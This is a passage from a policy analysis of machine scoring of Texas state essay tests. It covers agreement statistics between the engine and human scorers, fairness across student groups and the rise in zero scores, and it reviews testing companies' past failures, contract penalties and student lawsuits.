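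This argument mostly doesn't apply to essay scoring. The engine predicts the score a human would give to work the student has already done, so the state can check the prediction against real scores immediately. Some of the criticism still applies, notably that people change their behaviour to suit a measure. If teachers learn that an engine rewards length, students will write longer essays. But a human reading is a fair test of a student's writing, and there is no similar test of whether a defendant would have committed a crime. The case for keeping software out is therefore much stronger for predictions about people than for scores of their work. In this respect, fraud flags in benefits systems are like predictions about people, and eligibility calculations are like essay scores.

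### How good the human is

Both the right to a human decision and the outright ban assume that a human would do better, and research gives reasons to doubt it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Green also worries that requiring oversight makes things worse, because an agency can defend a bad system by pointing to the official who signs off on its output.

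Laboratory studies show how this happens. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. When a computer aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly about 59% of the time, while students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked online volunteers to estimate whether defendants would reoffend or miss court. Volunteers who saw an algorithm's prediction did better than those who did not see one, but worse than the algorithm alone, and they could not tell when it was wrong. The predictions also raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white defendants.

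Houston's teacher dismissals suggest that officials defer to scores for institutional as well as psychological reasons. An official who has to answer for departing from a score, but not for following it, will usually follow it. The district said that hearing officers could give the SAS score as much or as little weight as they liked. Smith thought it "beggars belief" that an officer could disregard the number the school board itself used to define an ineffective teacher. The teachers also alleged that principals had to bring their classroom ratings into line with the scores, which the district denied.

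The evidence against human review is more mixed than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants, about a school deciding which teacher's contract not to renew. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff in Pennsylvania who used a risk score to help screen calls about child abuse. A technical fault had made the system show some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow those than correct ones, even though overriding the system sometimes required a supervisor's approval.

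The Pennsylvania staff probably differed from the volunteers in the defendant study because they had more information besides the score. The call screeners had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit. The volunteers had a short profile and a number. These are only two studies, in very different settings, but they are consistent with Colorado's insistence on primary evidence and with common sense, since a reviewer who looks mainly at the machine's output has little basis for disagreeing with it.

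Essay scoring is one of the easier areas in which to give reviewers what they need, because the main evidence is an essay of a page or two. Texas already hides the engine's score from its human scorers, so they cannot defer to it. A state that did the same for appeals would avoid much of the trouble Green describes. Human scorers would still sometimes disagree, so two independent readings are safer than one for a student near the passing mark.

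Giving students reasons is harder than having a person read their essays. An engine like the one in Texas produces a probability for each possible mark, but no statement such as "the second paragraph does not support the claim". Software could write an explanation afterwards, perhaps a convincing one, but it might have nothing to do with how the engine reached the mark. Human scorers in large testing programmes usually record only a number too. To give a student a reason, a person will have to read the essay against the rubric and write a sentence or two, which takes a few minutes longer than scoring it. That seems a modest thing to ask of a state for the relatively small number of students whose diplomas depend on the result.

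## Do machine scores match human scores, and for which students?

Paying for human readings makes most sense where the engine is most likely to be wrong, and the likelihood of error varies a great deal with the kind of answer. Texas has published the most detailed figures, which compare the engine with human scorers on a random tenth of the 9.7 million answers from spring 2024. That sample came to about 917,000 answers after Cambium set aside those with condition codes. The Texas Education Agency gives results for 24 questions.

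| Type of answer | Engine matches the human score exactly | Two humans match exactly | QWK, engine and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a sentence (0 or 1 point) | 93% to 98% | 90% to 97% | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| Short reading answer (0 to 2 points) | 72% to 82% | 68% to 84% | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Essay, conventions (0 to 4 points) | 54% to 61% | No second total exists | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| Essay, ideas (0 to 6 points) | 49% to 59% | No second total exists | 0.86 to 0.92 |

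On 15 of the 16 short-answer questions, the engine matched the human score more often than two humans matched each other. That doesn't make it a better judge than a person, because an engine can match humans more often just by scoring more consistently. Suppose each human gives an answer its most typical mark 85% of the time and one particular other mark the rest of the time. Two humans will then agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, while a machine that always predicted the typical mark would match a human 85% of the time. So an engine ought to beat the human rate, and one that only equals it has probably made some mistakes of its own.

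The exception was a tenth-grade reading question. Two humans matched on 84.1% of answers and the engine matched the human score on 79.5%, a gap of 4.6 percentage points, within the 5.25 that Texas allows. But Cambium had used about a quarter of those answers to fit the engine. On the 1,919 answers it had held back, the engine matched only 77.0%, which put the gap over the limit. The agency called this result close to the threshold and relied on the larger sample, where every question passed. For this question at least, a test on new answers would have been fairer.

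### How half the scores can differ when the QWK is 0.87

On the grade 10 essays, the engine and the human scorers gave the same total for ideas only 49.8% of the time, yet their QWK was 0.87. A small example shows how both can be true.

| Essay | Human score | Engine score | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The average squared gap is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. To find the disagreement expected by chance, pair each human score with all four engine scores. The sixteen squared gaps add up to 136, an average of 8.5. So

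QWK = 1 − (0.5 ÷ 8.5) = 0.94

although the engine got only half the essays exactly right. Now take four essays of similar quality, to which the human gives 2, 3, 3 and 4 and the engine gives 2, 4, 3 and 3. The engine again misses two essays by one point, but the chance disagreement falls to 1, and the QWK falls to 0.5. The engine has made the same mistakes in both cases. The first QWK is higher because the essays there range from terrible to excellent, which makes them easy to put in order.

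Tenth-graders' essays vary a lot too. With this kind of weighting, the chance disagreement equals the two variances plus the square of the difference between the averages. For ideas in grade 10 that is

2.04² + 2.08² + 0.11² ≈ 8.5

A quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.87 here means an average squared difference of about 1.1 between machine and human scores, so the two typically differ by around one point. Two unrelated sets of scores would typically differ by nearly three points. Machine and human scores differed by one point on 38.0% of essays and by two or more on 12.2%.

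That is good enough to compare schools, because misses in opposite directions mostly cancel out. It is much less reassuring for a student near a cut score, the lowest total that earns a given result. In 2024, Texas students normally had to pass the tenth-grade English test to graduate. Among 1,000 students who fell one point short and whose essays only the engine scored, human scorers would have given a little under a quarter at least one more point for ideas, if the misses split about evenly between too high and too low. A similar number of students who had just passed would have lost a point.

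Sending doubtful essays to human scorers reduces this problem only slightly. The engine matched human scores on 32.9% of the tenth-grade essays it was least confident about, so its confidence estimate does identify hard cases. Without those essays, the match rate rises only from 49.8% to about 52%.

Humans would not do much better at reproducing a particular total. Two individual scorers had a QWK of 0.75 with each other on tenth-grade ideas. Measurement specialists estimate the reliability of a sum of two marks with the Spearman-Brown formula:

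2 × 0.75 ÷ (1 + 0.75) = 0.86

A second pair of humans would thus agree with the first pair at about 0.86, almost the same as the engine did. Most of the uncertainty near the pass mark comes from the difficulty of marking essays, and replacing the engine with a single hurried reader would not remove it. The same calculation makes the state's minimum QWK of 0.70 for essays look low. If Texas let the engine fall no more than 0.10 below humans, as it does for short answers, the minimum for this essay would be about 0.76, which the engine would also have passed comfortably.

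### Results for different groups of students

Agreement between the engine and human scorers differed little among the seven student groups the agency checked. For ideas, the QWK ranged from 0.87 to 0.89, and the engine's average in each group was within 0.04 standard deviations of the human average. Scores matched exactly more often for English learners (57.3%) than for White students (50.8%), probably because more English learners' essays scored zero, and zeros are easy to agree on.

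Two results reached or exceeded a limit. On the troublesome tenth-grade reading question, the engine fell too far below the human agreement rate for boys (5.5 percentage points) and English learners (5.8). In third grade, the engine scored White students' spelling and grammar 0.15 standard deviations lower than humans did, exactly at the limit, compared with 0.08 lower for low-income students. If the engine is less fair to disadvantaged students than human scorers are, these averages do not show it.

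How well a student writes seems to matter more. The engine tends to avoid the ends of the scale. In all eight grades, it gave fewer zeros for ideas than humans gave the same essays. In grade 3, humans gave 16% of students full marks for conventions, while the engine gave them to 9%. But in grades 4, 7 and 10, the engine gave full marks for conventions slightly more often than humans did. Still, in several grades the engine scored some weak writers higher than humans did and some strong writers a point lower.

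The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* quotes an anonymous former Texas scorer who worries that students who write in a "flowery" way get lower scores than they deserve. The third-grade figures fit that worry only loosely, because they concern spelling and grammar, not style. A better test would be to have experienced teachers pick out original essays before anyone scored them, then compare those essays' machine and human scores.

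The agency also did not report results separately for students with disabilities. It grouped all English learners together, so an engine that mis-scored Vietnamese speakers but not Spanish speakers could pass. The comparison leaves out automatic zeros, so it would not show whether one group receives them more often than others.

### What agreement with humans can prove

The people who ran the scoring also produced these figures, and they conclude in their report that the scoring is "accurate, reliable, and fair". Small, harmless errors suggest that nobody outside read the report closely. For example, it gives the engine's share of the scoring as 72.2% in one place and 71.8% in another. The agency deserves credit for publishing the failed checks as well as the successful ones, but an outsider might have asked for different checks.

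A more serious limitation is that the retraining data were mostly answers on which two humans had agreed. For the tenth-grade essay, the QWK between two scorers for ideas was 0.83 in the retraining data and 0.75 in the full random sample. This is probably because an essay on which scorers differ widely has to wait for an expert, and Cambium could not wait. Cambium had only 376 tenth-grade essays left to test the new model, so its match rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The full random sample partly makes up for these limitations because it includes the hard essays.

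Better sampling would not show how good the human scores are. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) separate validity from reliability, which is whether a second marking would give the same result. In their example, different markers would score a ten-word spelling test identically, but the scores would reveal little about how well a child writes. Christodoulou and Wheadon have a commercial interest in the subject because they run No More Marking, which uses AI to judge pupils' writing, but the distinction is sound.

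The Texas engine measures features such as syntax, spelling, paragraphing and sentence variety, along with features related to meaning. If trained scorers, working quickly from a rubric, undervalue an unusual argument or a phrase carried over from another language, an engine fitted to their scores will undervalue it too, and the agreement statistics will still look excellent. The Texas data cannot rule this out because they compare the engine only with the same group of scorers.

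### The rise in zeros

Texas districts worried less about the agreement rates than about the number of students whose essays scored zero. Complaints began with the first machine-scored tests, in December 2023. Menchaca reports that the agency cited causes other than machine scoring, including that many of those students were retaking the exam. That is plausible for December, when the state gave only the high school tests, but it can't explain the zeros in spring 2024, when whole grades took the test.

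In NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system, giving thousands of students zeros*, Dallas superintendent Stephanie Elizalde said 45% to 50% of scores there were zeros, depending on the grade. In Austin, administrator Dillon Finan told trustees that 36% of students across the state had scored zero out of 10, including 48% in fifth grade. The Austin Chronicle's *Can Confidence in the STAAR Test Get Any Lower?* gives Finan's total as 846,231 zeros, "one out of every six students". That is a share of all 5 million or so pupils in Texas, most of whom did not write one of these essays. Students in grades 3 to 8 wrote about 2.3 million essays. Finan's count probably covers those grades, which would make the rate 37%.

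Finan also said that "a machine gave them a zero on their test, not a person", which can be checked against the state's own figures. The first two columns cover the random sample, without condition codes, and show who gave a zero for ideas, which makes the whole essay's score zero. The last column covers all essays.

| Grade | Zeros from humans | Zeros from the engine, same essays | Automatic zeros, share of all essays |
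|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 26% | 16% |
| 4 | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| 5 | 47% | 38% | 7% |
| 6 | 33% | 27% | 8% |
| 7 | 21% | 20% | 7% |
| 8 | 22% | 19% | 9% |
| 9 | 32% | 28% | 12% |
| 10 | 23% | 21% | 9% |

If people had scored every fifth-grade essay, there would have been more zeros. This is strong evidence that the engine's scoring did not cause the rise, and it supports the agency's statement to NBC DFW that the increase was "unrelated to automated scoring".

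The agency blamed the rubric. A spokesperson said the old one gave some credit for any attempt at an answer, whereas the new one gives zero to an off-topic essay, even in perfect English. An on-topic essay can also get zero. If it has a controlling idea but no introduction or conclusion, and little development, it can earn nothing for ideas, which makes the whole score zero out of 10. If the state wants to know whether children can spell and punctuate, this rule discards that information for the weakest writers.

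The redesigned test, with its new essays, first ran in spring 2023, when humans did all the scoring. If the same rubric applied then, the agency cannot explain the increase in zeros from 2023 to 2024 by the rubric alone. The questions might have been harder, the scorers stricter or the students less prepared. Superintendents pointed out that their pupils had made good progress on other tests, but those tests may not require an essay.

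Automatic zeros are a separate issue because the software assigns them on its own. In grades 3 to 8 there were about 220,000, roughly a quarter of Finan's total. Third-graders are the most likely to receive one. Almost one in ten wrote fewer than nine words, and another 5.4% copied most of their essay from the passage or the question.

Districts had reason to think that people read essays with condition codes. The Texas Education Agency's *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), a letter dated March 1, five weeks before the spring test, repeated the agency's assurance that trained scorers read these essays, expressly including very short and copied ones. Either the practice changed before the spring test or the letter was wrong. In either case, a district that relied on the letter would have misunderstood its own students' results.

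The letter allowed a district to ask how many of its December zeros were blank, how many had a condition code and how many were ordinary text, and to make an appointment to view the ordinary text. But the district had only until March 12 to apply, and the agency would not discuss scoring or rescoring at the viewing.

Three comparisons would help separate the possible causes of the rise in zeros. To test whether the scorers or the students had changed, one group of people could mark a mix of 2023 and 2024 essays using one rubric, without knowing the year. If the 2024 essays still got more zeros, the scorers' standards would not be the reason, though harder questions might be. The same people could mark some essays under both the old and new rules to test the effect of the rubric. They could also read a few hundred essays that got automatic zeros to check those scores.

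Nobody has published that last reading, but results for a similar label offer some evidence. Expert scorers read the essays that the software flags for unfamiliar words. In third grade, they gave 97% of these 1,868 essays a zero for ideas, so 50 or 60 children earned points that an automatic zero would have denied them. If human scorers would have given points to even 1% of the roughly 320,000 automatic zeros across all grades, more than 3,000 students lost points. The agency has nonetheless suggested that it might stop sending the unfamiliar-word essays to people.

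### Bias, drift and gaming in newer systems

In 2012, researchers at the Educational Testing Service, which ran the TOEFL and GRE exams, found that their scoring engine agreed closely with human scorers for most groups but gave test takers from China higher scores than people did. That engine is no longer in use, but the study showed that close agreement on average can hide a large difference for one language group. The Texas categories are too broad to detect that kind of difference.

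Recent work on younger pupils has focused more on teachers' views. A study by WIDA, a research organisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, found that teachers of young language learners trusted automated scoring to be consistent and fast but doubted that it could capture the nuances of multilingual pupils' writing. These doubts are not evidence of scoring errors, and WIDA itself supplies states with English proficiency tests. Still, statistics on agreement between machine and human scores cannot easily settle the doubts, because a hired scorer with no experience of multilingual pupils may miss the same nuances.

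Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, raise different problems. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) describes research in which the models marked too generously and did not reliably show how students were performing. The study concerned universities and does not apply directly to engines like the Texas one, which Cambium fits to thousands of scored answers for each question. A state can correct uniform generosity fairly easily by adjusting all the marks, but it is harder to fix a model that is generous to only some kinds of writing. A state whose vendor wants to bring in a language model should therefore ask for results at each score level as well as the average.

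Both kinds of system can drift. The Texas agency told The Austin Chronicle that if the engine stops matching human scores, the agency pauses scoring, retrains the engine and rescores the affected answers. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas, doubts that such vigilance lasts. "People stop checking", he told the paper. He thinks the successful rescoring requests are concerning but not decisive. That seems right, because districts choose which essays to send back. If human scorers are stricter one year, a retrained engine also learns to be stricter, and the lower scores may be mistaken for a decline in students' writing.

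In 2014 Les Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at MIT, and a group of students built a program that turned a few keywords into grand-sounding but meaningless essays, and commercial scoring engines gave some of them high marks. Engines have changed since, and the Texas condition codes would catch copied and repeated text. But the published results cover essays that students wrote in earnest, so they do not show how the engine scores a long, fluent, meaningless essay or what happens as teachers adapt. Sarah Walker, an English teacher in Austin, told The Austin Chronicle that she thought she had once used AI to mark a practice essay so that her students would know "who's going to be your evaluator". The state's engine is a different kind of program, so the practice may have taught them the wrong lesson.

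A scoring system built on a chatbot would be open to a newer trick, in which a student writes instructions to the system in the essay. The Texas engine cannot follow such instructions because it only chooses among possible scores.

In an Education Week opinion piece titled *You Can Use AI to Create Assessments in a Snap. You Shouldn't*, Cipriano, Huggins-Manley and Lu (2026) urge caution about using AI to build tests and interpret the results, as well as to score them. The title goes too far for scoring in Texas, where the engine agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. The concern about interpretation is harder to dismiss, because a school or an official can treat a single student's score as exact when the engine matches human scorers only well enough for a state average.

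### A study that would settle it

A state could answer most of these questions with essays it already holds. It would start with the kind of random sample an independent auditor would draw, including essays given automatic zeros, and add more essays from students close to the pass mark, students with disabilities and the main language groups. Two pairs of independent scorers would then mark every essay blind.

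The most important comparison is between two differences: how far the engine's scores are from the first pair of human scorers' scores, and how far the second pair's scores are from them. If the engine's scores are no further away, for every group of students and near the pass mark, a state has little reason to prefer another human reading to the engine's score. If they are further away for one group, the state knows to send that group's essays to human scorers. To check whether human scorers share a blind spot, a panel of teachers experienced with multilingual pupils would mark some of the same essays without time pressure and explain their scores.

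The study should also include another piece of writing by each student, such as a class essay. If one set of test scores, machine or human, predicted the quality of that second piece better than the other, that would be evidence that it measures writing better. Every other part of the design treats the test's own scorers as the final authority. The state could check for drift by running last year's engine on this year's essays, and for gaming by adding essays that teachers had deliberately padded.

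In 2024 New Hampshire returned to human scoring, for the first time in at least five years according to Gibson. This nearly provided the data needed to compare machine and human scores. Once the engine was ready for the new prompts, the state could have had it score the same essays without affecting any child's result.

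## Have contract penalties kept testing companies from failing?

If a study found that a scoring engine had marked one group of students wrongly, the state would turn first to its contract with the vendor. Testing companies have been compensating states for mistakes for more than twenty years. Hardly any of those mistakes involved AI, although the wrong essay scores in Massachusetts in 2025 did. Most came from answer keys, scoring tables and overloaded servers. The older failures are still good evidence about remedies, because a state can only withhold money, replace the company or sue, whether a person or an AI system made the mistake.

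The last of the seven failures in the table involved a licensing exam for lawyers, but as in the others, a public body paid a company to test people who had not chosen that company.

| Failure | Cause | Effect on test takers | What the company lost | Later public work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota 2000, NCS | Six maths questions scored wrongly | 7,930 wrongly failed, including 54 seniors denied diplomas | About $300,000, or 10% of a $3 million contract | Kept for at least a year, then replaced; its owner, Pearson, was back by 2015 |
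| Texas 2016, ETS | Faults in online testing and logistics | More than 14,000 lost answers | $5.7 million in damages, or 2% of a $280 million contract, and $15 million in required spending | Kept the contract |
| Tennessee 2016, Measurement Inc. | Online system crashed, paper tests came late | Testing disrupted across the state | A $108 million contract, after payments of $545,000 | Scores essays in New Jersey as a subcontractor |
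| Tennessee 2018, Questar | Software bugs, slow servers, an unauthorised change | Two weeks of delays and interrupted tests | $2.5 million off that spring's bill for online testing | Kept for another year |
| Mississippi 2017, Pearson | Wrong scoring table | 951 early scores in doubt, 10 students graduated by mistake | About $24 million of future work | Work in other states, including Texas |
| Mississippi 2024, NWEA | Faulty question data | Most first results wrong, 12 students graduated late | A contract averaging $8.2 million a year | Its parent company kept another state test |
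| California bar exam 2025, Meazure Learning | Online exam system failed | Widespread disruption | $5.25 million and an unpaid $1.36 million invoice, about twice the $3.24 million in agreements | Too recent to tell |

### Companies that paid and stayed

National Computer Systems, which Pearson bought later in 2000, scored a maths test that Minnesota students had to pass to graduate. Bowman (2000), in *Minn. Extends Testing Contract Despite Scoring Mistakes*, reported that more than 47,000 students got wrong scores. The state withheld about a tenth of the contract's value and then renewed the contract for a year. Christine Jax, the education commissioner, said she first wanted to "throw the bums out", but her staff showed her that there wasn't a "blemish-free testing company out there".

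In 2015–16, Educational Testing Service's (ETS) first year running Texas's state tests, more than 14,000 students lost answers, according to Community Impact (2016). Results also arrived so late that the education commissioner, Mike Morath, scrapped those for fifth and eighth grade, EdWeek Market Brief's *Assessment Fallout* reports. Morath charged ETS $5.7 million in liquidated damages and directed it to spend $15 million on improving its service. Only the first sum was a penalty in the usual sense, because ETS spent the second on its own systems. ETS also spent about $20 million helping districts cope, which brought its total costs to roughly $41 million, or 15% of the contract, according to SM Corridor News' *Embattled STAAR Test Vendor Facing $20 Million Fine*.

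Two years later, tens of thousands of Texas students were kicked out of the testing software or had connection problems. The state fined ETS $100,000 that time, less than 0.05 percent of the contract, according to the Texas Tribune's *Texas Education Agency penalizes testing vendor over STAAR glitches* (2018). It also announced that it would invite new bids. By spring 2024, Cambium and Pearson were running the tests.

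The Tennessee Comptroller's *New Audit Examines TNReady Testing Failures* (2018) attributes many of the April 2018 problems to Questar Assessment, the company running the online tests. Questar had changed its text-to-speech software, which reads questions aloud, without formally notifying the education department, and the change contributed to the disruption. It also had too few people answering the phones. Districts did not learn when interrupted tests would be recovered, so they could not tell which students had finished.

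The auditors also found that the department's work plan with Questar was not detailed enough to show whether the company was meeting its deadlines, and that the department had not properly checked the internal controls of its outside technology suppliers. The text-to-speech finding is the most relevant to machine scoring. Questar made the change without permission, and the department had no reliable way to find out in time. A clause requiring approval for a new version of a scoring engine will fail in the same way unless the state can see which version is running.

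The Tennessee Department of Education's *Update on Steps to Improve TNReady & Protect Taxpayers' Investments* (2018) announced the $2.5 million reduction in Questar's bill. In October, the state and Questar signed an amendment with new requirements for the company. 3B Media News' *State Says TNReady Test Failure Not Caused by Cyber Attack* reports that the state kept Questar for the following school year but moved test design to ETS. ETS had bought Questar in 2017, so the work went from a subsidiary to its parent company.

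Other states that kept their vendors recovered similar shares of their contracts. Florida charged NCS $4 million, about 6% of its contract, for delivering results almost a month late. Nevada settled with Harcourt for $425,000, 18% of a $2.36 million contract, after a badly formatted computer file led the company to fail students who had passed. Nevada's board also warned that another "significant" error would end the contract at once, according to Education Week (2002). These percentages depend on contract length. ETS's $5.7 million was 2% of a four-year contract but about 8% of an average year's payments.

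### Companies that lost the work

In April 2016, two years before Questar's failure, Tennessee cancelled its five-year contract with another vendor, Measurement Inc., after the company's online test crashed and the paper replacements arrived late. Chalkbeat's *Fired testing company seeks $25.3 million for work on TNReady's bumpy rollout* (2017) reports that the state had paid only $545,000 and that the company sued for the rest of what it said it was owed. Tennessee filed a counterclaim, and the dispute was still unresolved in 2018.

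Dismissing the company was also expensive. *Tennessee Gives Pearson 'Emergency' Test Scoring Contract* (Molnar, 2016) reports that hiring Pearson to score that year's tests cost about $18.5 million for seven months, compared with an average of $21.6 million a year for the whole programme under the cancelled contract. Unless Measurement Inc. won its claim, Tennessee therefore spent slightly less than in an average year, but its testing season was ruined.

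Mississippi has dismissed two companies. In June 2017 Pearson told the state it had used the wrong table to score a history exam for students about to graduate. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state board revoked the contract and hired Questar to replace Pearson. The state counted this as the third Pearson error to affect its students. In 2012 Pearson transposed the answer choices to a biology question, and 126 students received failing scores. Ten students graduated because of the 2017 error and kept their diplomas, according to the Associated Press' *10 graduate thanks to test errors, but will keep high school diplomas* (2017), and the state found no one whom the error had wrongly kept from graduating.

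In 2024 most of the test results that Mississippi first received from NWEA, a division of the publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, were wrong. The company had used faulty item parameters, the numbers that describe how hard each question is, which put the boundaries between achievement levels in the wrong places. Our Tupelo reports that 12 students in seven districts became eligible to graduate after the rescoring. None had passed the test, but Mississippi lets students qualify by combining a good enough score with their class grades. The state board ended the contract in July and gave Data Recognition Corporation an emergency contract for the next year. Houghton Mifflin Harcourt kept the state's alternative assessments.

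The State Bar of California, which hired Meazure Learning to run its February 2025 exam, is a rare case of an agency recovering more than it had agreed to pay. The California State Auditor (2026) lists agreements with the company worth $3,241,987. After the exam broke down, the State Bar sued for breach of contract and fraud. It later alleged, based on the company's internal documents, that Meazure had made promises it knew it could not keep. In summer 2026 Meazure agreed to pay $5.25 million and waive an invoice, which the State Bar of California said would help offset the refunds and stipends it had given applicants. According to the ABA Journal's *California State Bar settles suit with vendor over troubled exam*, neither side admitted wrongdoing, and the auditor put the exam's direct costs at $5.1 million, with millions more in lost revenue and legal costs. The settlement therefore covered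 the direct costs but probably not the whole loss, and it took more than a year of litigation.

### Whether students can sue the company

Students are not parties to the testing contract, so their main way to sue the company is for negligence. A student must show that the company owed students a duty to take care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a harm that can legally be compensated with money.

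Minnesota's students got further with this kind of lawsuit than anyone had before. Several families sued NCS directly in 2000, and their cases became a class action on behalf of everyone affected. Shortly before the trial, Judge Allen Oleisky let the students ask for punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating for a loss. He had seen enough evidence that the error followed years of quality control problems, according to FairTest's *Minnesota Students Win Lawsuit*. NCS then settled.

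Pugmire (2002) reports in *NCS Pearson settles testing lawsuit for $7 million* that payments ranged from $362.50 up to $16,000 for students who had missed their graduation ceremony or dropped out. A company lawyer expected five or six students to receive the highest amount and many to receive nothing. If NCS paid out the full $7 million, it paid an average of about $880 for each student it had wrongly failed, and some 23 times what the state had withheld. Few lawyers would take one student's case for $362.50, so the class action was probably the only practical way for most students to recover anything.

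Because the case settled, no court ruled that a testing company owes a duty to the students it scores, and a judge in another state could still decide that it does not. People who pay for a test themselves can sue more easily. In *Russo v. NCS Pearson*, students sued over the October 2005 SAT, a college admissions exam, after a scanning problem gave 4,411 students scores that were too low. They had paid the College Board, which runs the SAT, and it accepted that it had a contract with them. According to FairTest's *SAT Scoring Error Lawsuit, Regulatory Legislation Advance*, the judge let contract and negligence claims go ahead against both the College Board and NCS Pearson. The parties proposed a $3 million settlement in 2007, or about $680 for each underscored student before legal fees.

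The SAT case also shows how hard it can be to prove harm. The students asked Judge Joan Ericksen to order corrections to 613 scores that were too high, arguing that the people who received them had an unfair advantage. Ericksen (2006), in *Russo v. NCS Pearson, Inc*, refused, partly because colleges consider much more than one score, and called the alleged harm speculative. A Minnesota senior had a much simpler case, because the wrong score by itself had blocked the diploma. A student placed in remedial English because of a wrong essay score would be closer to the SAT students' position.

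NCS Pearson added that it had only scanned the answer sheets and never knew which answers were correct. A subcontractor that supplies human scorers or a company that supplies part of an engine could make a similar argument.

The California bar exam comes closer to state testing. Test takers sued Meazure, which replied that it had no contract with them because they had paid their fees to the State Bar, according to the law firm Sauder Schelkopf (2025). The two sides reached a preliminary settlement in August 2026 (TaxProf Blog, *Law Grads Settle Class Action Related to California Bar Exam*), so this case is also unlikely to produce a ruling on the question.

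*Standardized Tests, Erroneous Scores, and Tort Liability*, by the legal scholar Vincent Johnson, argues that courts should make testing companies liable for careless scoring where that would not burden them unduly. Johnson argues that contract law and test disclosure laws leave gaps, and that liability would compensate students and give companies a reason to take care. The lawyer for NCS warned in 2002 that such suits made testing "a very high-risk industry". That is a serious objection in a market with few companies, since more liability could raise prices or drive some of them out. But NCS's owner went on winning testing contracts.

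Students would find it harder to win a lawsuit over a wrong essay score than over a wrong answer key. Nobody could defend the scores NCS gave, but a company could argue that another person might have given a disputed essay the same score as the engine. Students would have a better chance suing over a definite mistake that affected many of them, such as an engine that nobody had trained on that year's question or a rule that gave zeros to the wrong essays.

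### Did the penalties work?

States recovered money in most of these cases, and several replaced the company. The cost to the company was often well above the formal penalty, as it was for ETS in 2016. Companies also changed their methods. After the SAT error, the College Board required two scans of every answer sheet, on different days and different machines, according to MPR News' *Proposed $3M settlement for wrong SAT scores* (2007). NCS's lawyer said the Minnesota error had improved the company's quality control.

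Whether a penalty prevents failures depends on what it does to the company's calculations. Roughly, an extra check pays for itself if

(fall in the chance of failure) × (cost of a failure to the company) > cost of the check

A check that costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious failure from 10% to 5% would be worth buying only if a failure would cost the company more than $20 million. The $5.7 million in damages would not have justified it, but the 2016 failure's total cost to ETS, $41 million, would have. The $100,000 penalty of 2018 would have justified spending at most $5,000 a year. States cannot simply set a huge sum in advance, because American courts generally refuse to enforce liquidated damages that are out of proportion to the likely loss.

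Losing future business could be a much stronger deterrent, but companies that lose a contract in one state often find work in another. Ten months after Mississippi hired Questar to replace Pearson, Questar's system failed in Tennessee. In spring 2019 it also failed in Utah, which also ended its contract. Questar sued and eventually paid the state more than $3.3 million, according to KSL's *Minnesota firm to pay Utah State Board of Education $3.3M*. Minnesota replaced NCS with Data Recognition Corporation, but by 2015 Pearson was running Minnesota's tests again, and the state twice suspended them because of computer problems. THE Journal's *Minnesota ED Renegotiates Pearson Contract in Face of Testing Outages* (2015) reports that Pearson accepted a smaller contract and provided free services. Nevada complained in 2016 that Data Recognition Corporation had missed deadlines, and Mississippi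 chose the company in an emergency in 2024.

Indiana had a similar experience. It reached a $3 million settlement with CTB over the 2013 collapse of its online tests and later switched to Pearson. WFYI (2016) reports that Pearson then released fourth-grade maths scores that wrongly counted a question.

Testing deadlines also weaken a state's bargaining position. Minnesota renewed with NCS partly to avoid delaying its next tests. In 2014 a Mississippi contract board postponed its review of a new agreement with Pearson until September, and the education department feared this would disrupt tests that about 16,000 students were due to take later that year, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Pearson Lands Common-Core Contract in Mississippi After Testing Standoff* (2014). The state signed with Pearson, two years after the biology error. Mississippi's later dismissals show that a determined board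 can still change vendors within weeks, but it relied on emergency contracts, which left little time to bargain.

Testing companies still seem to face little competition. New Jersey received two bids in 2023. In October 2025 the New Hampshire Department of Education (2025) asked to amend its contract with Cambium without seeking other bids, saying it had also awarded the original contract without seeking other bids. The contract's budget is about $15.9 million over five years.

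Penalties also do not fix the buyer's own mistakes. Kathy Cox, Georgia's school superintendent, told Education Week (2004) that after years of errors by several companies, she had to accept that "part of the problem was here". Georgia reorganised its testing office and raised pay to attract qualified staff. In Minnesota, NCS blamed the department for having no quality checks of its own and for responding slowly to the parent whose request to see an exam exposed the error.

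The evidence is fairly good that penalties compensate states, though usually modestly, but weak that they prevent failures. Pearson or the company it bought made clerical scoring errors in 2000, 2012 and 2017, despite a multimillion-dollar settlement after the first. But even a careful company that scored as many tests as Pearson would probably make several serious errors in seventeen years.

### Counting failures against successes

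Nearly all the cases that reach the newspapers are failures, so they can't show how often a strict contract prevented one. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to start with every state testing contract over, say, twenty years and record its damages clause, the number of bidders, the price, and each missed deadline or wrong score. They could then compare failures per year of testing under strict and lenient terms. States may adopt strict terms because they have already had trouble, and researchers would need to account for that.

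Even that might not settle the matter, because serious failures are rare. Suppose half the states had strict terms and half had lenient ones for twenty years, giving 500 years of testing under each. If strict terms cut the rate of serious failure from 4% a year to 2%, researchers would find about 10 failures under strict terms and 20 under lenient ones. Even if the terms made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance roughly one time in sixteen. Smaller breaches, such as late reports and short interruptions, would be more useful to compare because they happen much more often.

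Questar's work in spring 2019 would be a good place to start. That spring, it ran Tennessee's tests under the stricter terms of the October 2018 amendment, and its system failed in Utah. Comparing the two contracts and the number of interruptions under each would hold the company and the year constant, although the two states' tests and software probably differed.

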